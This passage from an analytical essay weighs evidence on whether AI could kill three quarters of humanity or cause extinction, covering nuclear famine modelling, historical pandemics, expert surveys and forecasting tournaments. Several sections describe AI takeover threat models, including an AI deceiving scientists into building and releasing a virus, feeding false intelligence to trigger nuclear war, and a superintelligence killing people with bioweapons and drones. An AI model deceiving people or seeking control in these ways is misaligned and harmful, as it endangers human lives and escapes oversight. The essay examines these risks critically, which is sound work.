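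Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that secretly releasing enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat", and it came closest to refuting the hypothesis. But people could attempt it without AI, and the team found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental".

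Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the aim of killing everyone
- control over physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died

The need to outlast its maintainers is a serious obstacle for any AI system like today's. If a pandemic killed most people, power stations and data centres would soon fail, and the AI would stop working while scattered survivors were still alive. Vermeer still thinks someone could build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident. He opposes a halt to AI development because people would lose its benefits. He recommends smaller nuclear arsenals, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance.

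Killing three quarters of humanity would be much easier for an AI system than causing extinction. The system would not have to hunt down remote communities, so it would not need to keep working after the power grid failed. Nobody would have to want extinction either, because a war that governments fought for familiar reasons might kill that many people.

### The arithmetic of the last survivors

Vermeer illustrates the difficulty of extinction with an imaginary pathogen that kills 99.99 per cent of people. One person in 10,000 survives, and in a world of 8 billion that leaves

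8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 people

He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so even this disease would fall far short of causing extinction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament set the threshold for extinction at a population below 5,000. A disaster would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent of people alive today to reach it.

The calculation also assumes that everyone catches the disease. If only a share *a* of the population catches it, and a share *f* of those infected die, the mortality share is *a* × *f*. A disease that killed everyone it infected but missed one person in a hundred would leave 83 million people alive. At this extreme, the number of survivors depends much more on how many people avoid infection than on how lethal the disease is. A toll of 75 per cent would also be hard to reach. A disease that infected 90 per cent of humanity would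 have to kill 83 per cent of those infected (0.75 ÷ 0.90) while health services and governments tried to stop it.

These figures cover each disaster separately, which may make survival look easier than it would be. The RAND report points out that a less lethal pathogen could be enough if someone also attacked the surviving population centres with nuclear weapons. A small group of survivors without industry or medicine would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. But an attacker who relied on several methods would have to make each of them work.

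The Existential Risk Observatory raised a different objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, arguing that an AI system could take control first and kill people later. The Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI system that forced a similar surrender could then kill people by any method, even one that took centuries.

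The Dutch example leaves out the German army, which had already overrun much of the country. The objection is still good, because the physical obstacles Vermeer describes come mostly from people who resist or hide. One reader replied under the essay that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question about methods of killing. Both points hold, but they concern different stages, because the death toll after a takeover depends on the AI system's goals.

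### A nuclear famine close to the 75 per cent mark

Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, led a 2022 study of how many people would starve after nuclear wars of different sizes. In the worst case, according to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*, 5 billion people could be "on the brink of death". Of the published calculations discussed here, this one comes closest to a loss of three quarters of humanity, and it doesn't involve AI.

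Most of these deaths would happen far from the explosions. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, where it could stay for years and block sunlight. The ground would cool, rainfall would drop and crops would fail. Xia and her colleagues used a climate model to estimate these changes and fed the results into models of crops and fisheries. They then worked out how many people each country could feed at the end of the second year, when stored food would have run out.

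The table shows their results. The last column is the number of people without food divided by 6.7 billion, the 2010 population of the countries in the study.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads and size | Killed by the blasts | Without food after two years | Share without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
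| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last describes a war in which Russia fights the United States and its allies, and China is also attacked. After that war, average temperatures over cropland would fall by almost 15 °C at their lowest, and the world's main crops would yield about 90 per cent fewer calories in the third and fourth years. In most countries, less than a quarter of the population would survive the second year. Australia and New Zealand would do much better, partly because Australian wheat grows well in the model's cooler conditions, though both would probably receive many refugees.

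If households also stopped wasting food, the number of people without food would fall to 5.1 billion, or 76 per cent. The same share of today's population would be 6.3 billion people, slightly more than the 6.2 billion that a 75 per cent loss represents. This conversion assumes that food production has grown in step with the population since 2010. The model calculates starvation as if everyone had survived the bombing, so adding the blast deaths to the famine deaths would count some people twice.

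### The assumptions about food

The model assumes that international trade in food stops, because countries facing hunger would keep what they grow. This assumption greatly affects the death toll after the smaller wars. With 47 million tonnes of soot, 2.5 billion people starve in the main calculation, but the same harvest could feed everyone if countries shared it equally, wasted nothing and gave people all the grain now fed to animals. Most of those deaths would therefore result from political decisions. After the largest war, some people would starve however countries shared the food.

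By contrast, the model's assumption about how people would share food within each country is optimistic. As many people as possible get 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough to stay alive and active, and everyone else gets nothing. No real government would ration food so efficiently, and more people could die if a country spread too little food across its whole population. The results in the table also assume that people eat half of the grain meant for livestock and animals eat the rest.

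Xia's team left out several ways people might adapt, including hardier crops, greenhouses, and foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms. They thought it would be hard to expand these in time for the second year. They also left out problems that would worsen the famine, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, and stronger ultraviolet light from ozone loss. These omissions affect the toll in opposite directions, so the estimate of 5.3 billion deaths is neither a maximum nor a cautious minimum.

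### The dispute about the soot

Critics have mostly disputed an earlier step, the amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere. Xia's team took six amounts from earlier research and calculated the effects of each. If the fires produced less soot, or if rain washed it out within weeks, the famine would be much smaller.

At the request of the US Congress, an expert committee reviewed this research in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (June 2025). The report contains no new modelling and gives no death toll. The committee found that researchers know too little about what would burn in a modern city. A blast can put out flames, but it can also leave smouldering rubble that grows into a larger fire. Existing models also cannot reliably predict how high the smoke would rise, which matters greatly because particles stay in the lower atmosphere for days or weeks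 but in the stratosphere for years.

The committee also questioned the size of the wars in earlier studies. It thought a country was more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. The largest of its four suggested scenarios has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in Xia's worst case. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that committee members at the launch urged researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes.

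Soot would not necessarily fall in proportion to the number of warheads. In Xia's table, 500 warheads on India and Pakistan produce 47 million tonnes of soot, while nearly nine times as many of the same size in the larger war produce about three times as much. The targets and how well they burn matter at least as much as the number of warheads. A war with 2,000 warheads could therefore fall well short of a 75 per cent loss or come fairly close to it, and the committee's review gives no basis for choosing between the two.

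Scientists have disagreed about how severely a nuclear war would cool the climate since the 1980s, when the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues warned of a "nuclear winter" and the weapons physicist Edward Teller replied that the science was too uncertain. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, shows that scientists at universities and civilian agencies still tend to expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests influence their judgement, since a plan to strike first is less useful if even a successful attack would leave the attacking country starving. University researchers who favour disarmament also have a stake in the answer.

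As Ross notes, the published studies largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet. They disagree about whether city fires would put that much there. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027, but the National Academies committee warned that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the explosions to the effects on society, so better fire models alone won't produce a firm death toll.

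### Whether AI could start such a war

Nuclear famine supports a forecast about AI only if AI makes nuclear war more likely. Heidy Khlaaf told CNN, in a story republished by Scripps News, that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, which limits how an AI system could reach the controls. She pointed out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to enter on a USB drive. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, uses Stuxnet to make the opposite point, because the worm did get in.

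Walsh also mentions giving the armed forces false intelligence, which requires no break-in. An isolated control system offers little protection if the president wrongly believes that missiles are on the way. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who studies nuclear risk, accepts that AI increases some of these dangers but says the real risk is still the weapons themselves.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 4 per cent chance that AI causes a large nuclear war this century, and a 25 per cent chance that the resulting famine kills at least three quarters of humanity. Multiplying the two adds 1 percentage point to her forecast that AI will kill that many people (0.04 × 0.25). It adds almost nothing to her estimate for extinction if she agrees with Vermeer that some people would survive. She would also have to decide when a war counts as caused by AI, because a false warning from an AI system might be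 only one of several reasons why leaders launched their missiles.

### What past disasters killed

No disaster in recorded history has come close to killing three quarters of the world's people, though some have killed that share of a region's people. The table gives rough figures, and historians disagree about those for all but the most recent event.

| Disaster | Regional toll | Share of the world's people |
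|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 14th century | More than a third of Europe | Up to about 20% |
| Disease and conquest in the Americas after 1492 | Perhaps 90%, over more than a century | About 10% |
| Influenza, 1918–20 | More than a fifth of Western Samoa | About 1 to 6% |
| COVID-19 | Varied widely by country | Less than 1% |

Regional figures can be misleading. The Americas lost about 90 per cent of their people, but this was only a tenth of humanity because most people lived on other continents. The 90 per cent is also not the death rate of any single disease, because diseases new to the Americas struck people who were also facing war, enslavement and hunger.

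Oceans would offer less protection now that aircraft can carry an infection around the world in a day. But people know how infections spread and can act on that knowledge. In 1918 American Samoa closed its ports and recorded no influenza deaths, while the disease devastated nearby Western Samoa. Vermeer's team thought such places would make it hard for a pandemic alone to reach everyone.

As a reason for optimism, Walsh writes that viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly, and that very deadly ones often kill people before they can infect many others. This is a tendency among pathogens that evolved naturally, though he calls it a rule of biology. It is much less reassuring about a pathogen designed to do harm, which is the case RAND considered.

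The historical record is also biased, because nobody could have recorded a disaster that killed everyone. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* points to cataclysms in the distant past that might wipe out humanity if they happened today. Losses above 20 per cent of the world's population are rare in the few thousand years of written history, but that doesn't rule them out, least of all from technologies that did not exist for most of that time.

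### Written scenarios of human extinction

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* to answer people who hear warnings about extinction and ask "But how?" They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and sort such events by who intended to kill: a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, an AI system, or nobody.

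The five kinds cover every possible case, so a society that wanted to survive would have to prevent all of them. Critch and Tsimerman count the result as intentional even if the killing began with a limited aim, as when a government sets out to destroy one enemy and the war then kills almost everyone. They leave out extinction through falling birth rates.

In the story of unintentional omnicide, robots gradually take over work and politics, and some gain legal rights. Farmland becomes more valuable for solar panels than for food, and people no longer have the money or votes to stop the change. Most of them starve. In the story about states, countries programme fleets of drones to retaliate whenever an enemy crosses certain lines. One small violation triggers another until the machines are fighting a world war that human leaders can no longer stop. The story about institutions ends with a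 robotics company releasing a disease during a conflict with governments, hoping to bargain with a vaccine.

These endings are vaguer about numbers than the word "omnicide" implies. The drone war kills almost everyone, but the company's disease kills "most humans", which could mean anything from 51 to 99 per cent. None of the stories estimates how much farmland would have to disappear, or how quickly, before billions of people starved. Xia's study makes that calculation for soot, and its estimated death toll changes by billions depending on the assumptions about how food is shared.

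Perhaps the best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. It follows AI development to a decision near the end of 2027, then splits into two endings. In one, developers slow down and humanity survives. In the other, they keep racing, and a superintelligence kills most people with a biological weapon, then sends drones after the survivors. The drones kill people in the isolated communities that Vermeer saw as the main obstacle, and robots run the economy, so it no longer needs human maintainers. The superintelligence therefore has the capabilities on RAND's list, but the story assumes that the technology has already arrived.

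Vivid detail can make a story seem more likely, but each added development makes the whole story less likely to come true. As with Carlsmith's chain of premises, a low probability for one story isn't a reason to dismiss the general danger, because other stories could end the same way. Critch and Tsimerman present their stories as avoidable possibilities and give no probabilities.

### Who would do the laboratory work

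The biological ending of *AI 2027* raises a practical difficulty because software cannot physically make a biological weapon by itself. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compared the task to building with Lego without instructions. In the CNN story that Scripps News carried, he said every piece has to go in at the right time and under the right conditions, or "the whole thing collapses". He added that developing drugs would be easy if a good design were enough. He also noted that people can already find plans for chemical weapons online, yet such weapons remain rare because governments control the materials and police the people who want them.

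Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project who worked on *AI 2027*, replied that an AI system could get people to do the work. Many scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. He said a much more intelligent system with the goal of causing harm could trick one of them into building and releasing a dangerous virus. Nate Soares suggested that such a system might not need a person if it could use an automated laboratory.

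Larsen's answer to the question of access is plausible, because controls on materials aim to stop people with bad intentions, and a deceived scientist at a respected laboratory would have good intentions and the right permits. RAND also included the ability to persuade and deceive people among its four requirements. But deception doesn't make the experiments more likely to work. Each failure would cause delays and give colleagues another chance to notice something odd, and the AI system would have to keep up the lie throughout. Trials that measure how much AI helps people in laboratories can test part of Xing's objection, but only for the AI systems available at the time.

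Soares thinks such details don't matter, because a superintelligence would find methods that humans can't imagine. Walsh compares asking people to imagine them to asking a dog to imagine thermonuclear war. In the CNN story on Scripps News, Soares said he worries about an AI that could start with almost nothing and end up with its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced. Xing calls this kind of argument "handwaving" and wants a chain of physical evidence before governments make laws.

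No study of bombs, germs and gases can put a firm upper limit on the danger, because an AI system might use unknown methods. But someone who expects an unknown weapon has no physical basis for predicting that it would kill everyone rather than three quarters of humanity, so that prediction has to rest on a view of what the AI system would be trying to do.

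## Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

Surveys can reach researchers who have never made a public statement about extinction, so they are a better guide to what the field as a whole expects than prominent people's forecasts are. The largest come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which asked AI researchers much the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The question about extinction was broader than whether AI will kill everyone, though journalists and campaigners often quote the results as the chance of that.

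### What researchers answered in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. All of them had published in the previous year in one of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). They were 15 per cent of the people contacted.

Each participant received at most one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. Those given the standard version estimated the probability of future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment ...". The second version specified human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause, and the third added a 100-year time limit to the standard wording.

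| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22 points | 20 points |

These answers are inconsistent with each other. Losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so a disaster caused that way can't be more likely than one caused by AI advances in general. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave higher estimates. The 3.2-point gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error (the typical size of a difference that arises by chance), so it is unlikely to be due to chance in who received which version. Perhaps the estimates were higher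 because naming a cause brought a concrete story to mind.

The 100-year limit lowered the mean by less than two points, which suggests that respondents expect most of the danger to come within a century.

### Means, medians and a misquoted percentage

The means are about two or three times the medians because a probability can't fall below zero but can rise to 100 per cent. Suppose five researchers answer 1, 1, 5, 10 and 64 per cent. Their median is 5 per cent and their mean is 16.2 per cent, both the same as in the standard version of the survey. The highest answer contributes 12.8 points of that mean. The median describes a typical respondent, but the mean is the right figure for someone who would trust one respondent picked at random, because that person might be the one who answered 64 per cent.

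News reports have confused the median with the mean. IFLScience called the 5 per cent median the "mean prediction", but the actual mean is more than three times as high.

The survey's 58 per cent figure is also easy to misquote. Before the extinction questions, Grace and colleagues asked everyone to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent among possible long-run effects on humanity. The median for "extremely bad" effects, with human extinction as the example, was 5 per cent, and 57.8 per cent of respondents gave at least that much. About two thirds of those respondents gave 10 per cent or more, so the figure does not mean that 58 per cent of researchers believe there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

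Just over 68 per cent of respondents thought good effects were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

### Why the answers are not death tolls

The answers cannot be read as forecasts of deaths, because the question also covers "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which need not kill anyone. A researcher who answers 5 per cent may put the chance of extinction anywhere from zero to 5 per cent.

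Her answer sets no limit on her estimate of the chance that 75 per cent of people die. If an engineered pandemic killed three quarters of humanity and the 2.1 billion survivors rebuilt their societies, humanity would be neither extinct nor permanently disempowered. Someone who feared that kind of disaster most could answer 5 per cent to this question and still put the chance of 6.2 billion deaths at 10 per cent.

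### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. After they removed people they had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

The mean answer to the standard extinction question was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent, double the previous year's median. The mean across all three versions of the question, which drew 1,489 answers, was 18.2 per cent. About 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

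A small change in opinion could have doubled the median. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 per cent once half of the group answers 10 or more. In 2023 the share who did so was already between 41 and 51 per cent, depending on the version. The mean is less sensitive to rounding, and it rose by less than two points from about 16.6 per cent in 2023, when the three versions are pooled.

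Researchers' expectations about the speed of AI progress have changed far more than their estimates of extinction risk. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which they gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The mean answer to the standard extinction question went from 15.7 to 16.2 per cent, and the median stayed at 5 per cent. That question has no deadline, so expecting such machines sooner would raise the answers only of people who think faster development itself makes AI more dangerous.

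Researchers' estimates also vary widely around the typical figures. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that in the December 2024 survey a quarter of researchers gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. He argues that outsiders can usually trust experts who agree, but that these experts can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 17 per cent chance justify much the same policy. That may be true of modest precautions, but it is harder to accept for a worldwide halt. The spread rules out any claim that researchers in general regard the danger as negligible or close to certain.

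Shortly after Jacob Coxon's resignation, the online publication Cybernews ran a smaller poll, questioning 103 people between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes them as researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that had not been peer reviewed. More than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10 per cent or more, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. That share is no higher than in 2024, so the alarm of the preceding weeks may not have changed many researchers' minds. But with only 103 people, the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower, and a "catastrophe" need not mean extinction.

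Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute simplified the 10 per cent median in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), citing the AI Impacts surveys for "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if work on it continues. He left out disempowerment and added the condition that work continues, which wasn't in the survey question. That condition could change the estimate, since some researchers may have given low answers because they expect governments to step in.

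Language models also give this figure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the standard question. The median answer was 10.0 per cent, and nine in ten models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than among human experts. This agreement adds no independent support for the figure, because the models have probably learned from text that includes the published surveys.

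### People who work on AI safety

Estimates are much higher among people whose job is to prevent such disasters. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent, with a standard deviation of 24 points. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent. The most common range was 20 to 29 per cent, and nine people (15 per cent) answered 70 per cent or above.

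Nobody in the group went below 5 per cent, which had been the median answer among AI researchers in 2023.

The question covered every cause, including nuclear war and natural pandemics, so these are not estimates of death from AI either, although the group's work suggests that most respondents had AI in mind. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent and thought most of the danger lay in disempowerment. Another thought full extinction "fairly hard" to bring about and worried more about events such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Others disagreed about whether humanity would count as disempowered if it deliberately handed control to successors that shared its values.

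The attendees were also a highly selected group. People who think the risk is negligible seldom make a career of reducing it and are unlikely to be invited to a summit about it. A critic complained that the organisers had chosen people partly for their agreement with a set of ideas, circulated memos promoting those ideas, and then polled the same people. One organiser accepted that the group leaned towards a particular outlook but doubted that the memos had swayed many of them. The sample left out much of the range of opinion even within AI safety, partly because the published results included only the answers of people who consented.

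Self-selection may have had an even stronger effect at a public event at Harvard, where the audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger. Before it began, they answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 per cent and a median in the band from 40 to 60 per cent. But self-selection can't explain the whole tenfold difference between this median and the one from the 2023 survey, because the surveys were more than two years apart and the questions differed. The Harvard question included the word "unimpeded", which may have led people to imagine AI development without safeguards, and it offered bands of probability instead of a blank space for a number.

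AI researchers are a selected group too. People who expected AI research to end in catastrophe might have chosen another profession, and people whose careers depend on AI have a reason to think well of it. Both effects would lower researchers' estimates of the risk. The balance of informed opinion could therefore lie between their estimates and those of safety specialists, but it might not, and it might not be close to the actual risk.

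### The MIT study's five-year estimates

Another widely quoted figure of 10 per cent comes from the study by Saeri and colleagues. The study's 272 participants came from 37 countries and included policy advisers, technologists and two employees of an Australian bank, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. In late 2025 they answered anonymously in three rounds, and could read one another's reasoning and revise their estimates. AI Impacts, by contrast, collects each person's answer once, without discussion.

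For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030 if nobody took further measures against AI risks. MIT FutureTech, one of the groups that ran the study, then averaged the points. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses as catastrophic, along with comparable harm that is hard to measure, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

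Eighteen risks had an average estimated probability of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* lists the highest as dangerous capabilities, such as deception and self-replication, at 21.5 per cent, and cyberattacks and weapons, at 21 per cent.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) correctly reported 18 separate results. In a press release, however, the University of Queensland (2026) summed them up as "at least a 10 per cent chance" of catastrophe, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* turned this into a single 10 per cent chance. That understates what the experts said. The chance that at least one of the 24 risks leads to catastrophe can't be lower than the chance for dangerous capabilities alone, which is 21.5 per cent. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance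 of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

The risks aren't independent, since an AI system with dangerous capabilities could be used to carry out a cyberattack. Nobody asked the experts for a combined estimate, which could lie almost anywhere between these two values.

These figures are easy to overrate as evidence about mass death, since a single severe hurricane can cost more than 100 billion dollars. Even assuming practical measures to reduce the risks, the experts put five of the 24 risks above 10 per cent. Two of those five were environmental harm and the combination of inequality and unemployment, both of which could plausibly reach the threshold through financial losses alone.

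Dividing points among five boxes may also push estimates up. An expert with no idea what to expect might spread the points evenly and give 20 per cent to catastrophe, which is close to the highest averages in the study. The 24 averages differ, so the experts did not do this for every risk. Still, an expert who thinks a catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance has to give that box almost no points, even though the layout suggests a more even split.

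The MIT and AI Impacts results can't be compared, even though both include a well-known figure of 10 per cent. An expert who expects a very expensive cyberattack before 2030 but considers extinction impossible would give a high answer in the MIT study and zero in the AI Impacts survey. An expert who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but not until around 2050, would give a low answer in the MIT study and a high one in the AI Impacts survey. The table sets out the differences.

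| Group | Who answered | Outcome | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | 15% of those contacted | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, caused by AI | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% of those contacted | The same | No limit | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Attendees of the summit, February 2026 | 59 who agreed to publication | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34.1% |
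| MIT panel, late 2025 | 272 experts | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | 2025–2030 | Mean above 10% for each of 18 risks |

### The researchers who didn't reply

Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not respond, so their views are unknown. In 2024, about half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more, but that half made up only about 4 per cent of everyone invited. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate how worried researchers are overall.

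Even with a moderate response bias, a large minority of researchers would put the risk at 10 per cent or more. If those researchers were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, their true share would be 34 per cent instead of 51.

Grace and colleagues point out that low response rates are normal for surveys of this size. The median rate was 26 per cent across 199 surveys that they cite, but about 10 per cent is expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Their analysis of the 2023 survey found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. This is reassuring about characteristics that they could check for everyone on the list, but less so about opinions on extinction, which they could learn only from people who replied. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader blames doubts about its methods on misunderstandings, and concedes that the short write-up of the 2022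 survey may have contributed to them.

The 2024 sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues used to build the invitation list. Staff at some of these companies have been among the most outspoken about extinction, so including more of them might have raised the averages. For the same reason, the surveys are weak evidence of what the people who know most about unreleased systems believe.

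### How the form of a question changes the answer

Non-response may matter less than how people turn a vague worry into a number. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which Karger and colleagues (2023) varied how they asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI. People who first saw the odds of some rare events gave much lower answers, and the results differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, slightly less than the gap between 5 per cent and one in 20 million.

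People who rarely think about tiny probabilities may write "5 per cent" to mean "unlikely but possible". A list of rare events gives them a scale for smaller numbers, but it may also suggest that a small number is expected, so the lower estimate isn't necessarily closer to what they believe. The experiment mainly shows that many members of the public have no stable estimate.

The effect is probably smaller for AI researchers, because they work with probabilities. In the 2023 survey, those who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher answers, which led Grace and colleagues to doubt that a list of rare events would make researchers' estimates fall sharply. Researchers are still sensitive to wording. When asked about nearly the same event in two ways, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance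 for every occupation only by 2116.

The answers about severe outcomes have a similar problem. When respondents divided 100 per cent among good and bad long-run effects of advanced AI, they gave extremely bad ones a mean of 9 per cent. When Grace and colleagues asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, the mean was between 14 and 19 per cent. Extinction was the survey's own example of an extremely bad effect, so the broader category should have received the higher number. The answers could be consistent if respondents thought that disempowerment might be mild, or that AI could destroy humanity before it could do every job. More likely, respondents gave higher numbers because the direct question drew their attention to extinction.

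Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes this complaint about the AI Impacts surveys in particular, and critics quoted there think attention to speculative dangers distracts from discrimination and other present harms. However, a question isn't leading just because its subject is unpleasant. Respondents were free to answer zero, and a survey has to mention extinction to measure how likely people think it is.

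In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio.hu mentions, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This figure does not measure how likely they think extinction is, because a person can put the chance at 10 per cent and still worry more about a harm that she regards as certain. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 which developments deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, 83 per cent of respondents chose the spread of false information and 46 per cent chose powerful AI with badly set goals.

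### Why the experts disagree

Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain little of the disagreement about its risk. At the summit, people who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timing accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in those estimates.

Scepticism about power-seeking may explain more. In 2023 researchers rated how likely it was that some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median rating below even odds, and most versions of the argument that AI could take over depend on that trait. But after reading a summary of the argument that advanced AI will do what people ask for instead of what they want, 54 per cent of the same researchers called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the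 field.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field examined whether the disagreement stems from differences in what experts had read. He surveyed AI experts and found that many, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. This is consistent with the AI Impacts survey, in which respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher answers.

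Some sceptics might change their minds if they knew the arguments, since a researcher who has never come across the idea of instrumental convergence hasn't considered and rejected it. But worry also makes people read, and those who find the arguments weak on first hearing have little reason to study them further. Knowing a field's vocabulary doesn't make someone right about it, just as a theologian's knowledge of scripture doesn't settle whether God exists. A fairer test would give a random half of the sceptics the best arguments on both sides and compare the two halves' estimates some months later.

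## Forecasting tournaments, prediction platforms and markets

Surveys like those by AI Impacts record opinions that people may have formed in a few minutes. A forecasting tournament gives participants months to work on their answers, opponents to argue with and a reason to be accurate. Its organisers also have to define their questions precisely, so its results are easier than a p(doom) to relate to the loss of 75 per cent of humanity. The largest tournament on threats to humanity's survival was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

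### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate and biological risks. They made forecasts alone, discussed them with people from their own group, worked in mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of another team. They could revise their forecasts throughout. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

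Rewarding accuracy was difficult because nobody can pay a prize to the person who correctly predicts extinction, and many participants won't be alive in 2100 to learn who was right. Tetlock (2022), a psychologist known for his research on superforecasters, writes in *Improving judgments of existential risk* that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly and that it is hard to find short-term events that would show who is right about the long run. He recommends also testing how well people predict one another's judgements.

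For forecasts beyond 2030, the institute used a test of this kind, called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own estimates and predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and the people whose predictions came closest scored best. The idea is that careful people tend to arrive at similar answers, so thinking hard about the question is a good way to predict what they will say. But the method can't correct a mistake that everyone shares, because a forecaster who predicts the mistake scores well.

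The organisers also gave prizes for good written explanations. *The Extinction Tournament* raises the worry that superforecasters might lean towards low numbers because nobody can collect a prize if the world ends. But the post also notes that most of the money went to other things, such as persuasive arguments and forecasts of smaller disasters, and says the incentives probably don't explain the results.

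### The results and the limits they set

The table shows the median forecasts for disasters caused by AI, as reported by Hadshar, who wrote up these results with the institute.

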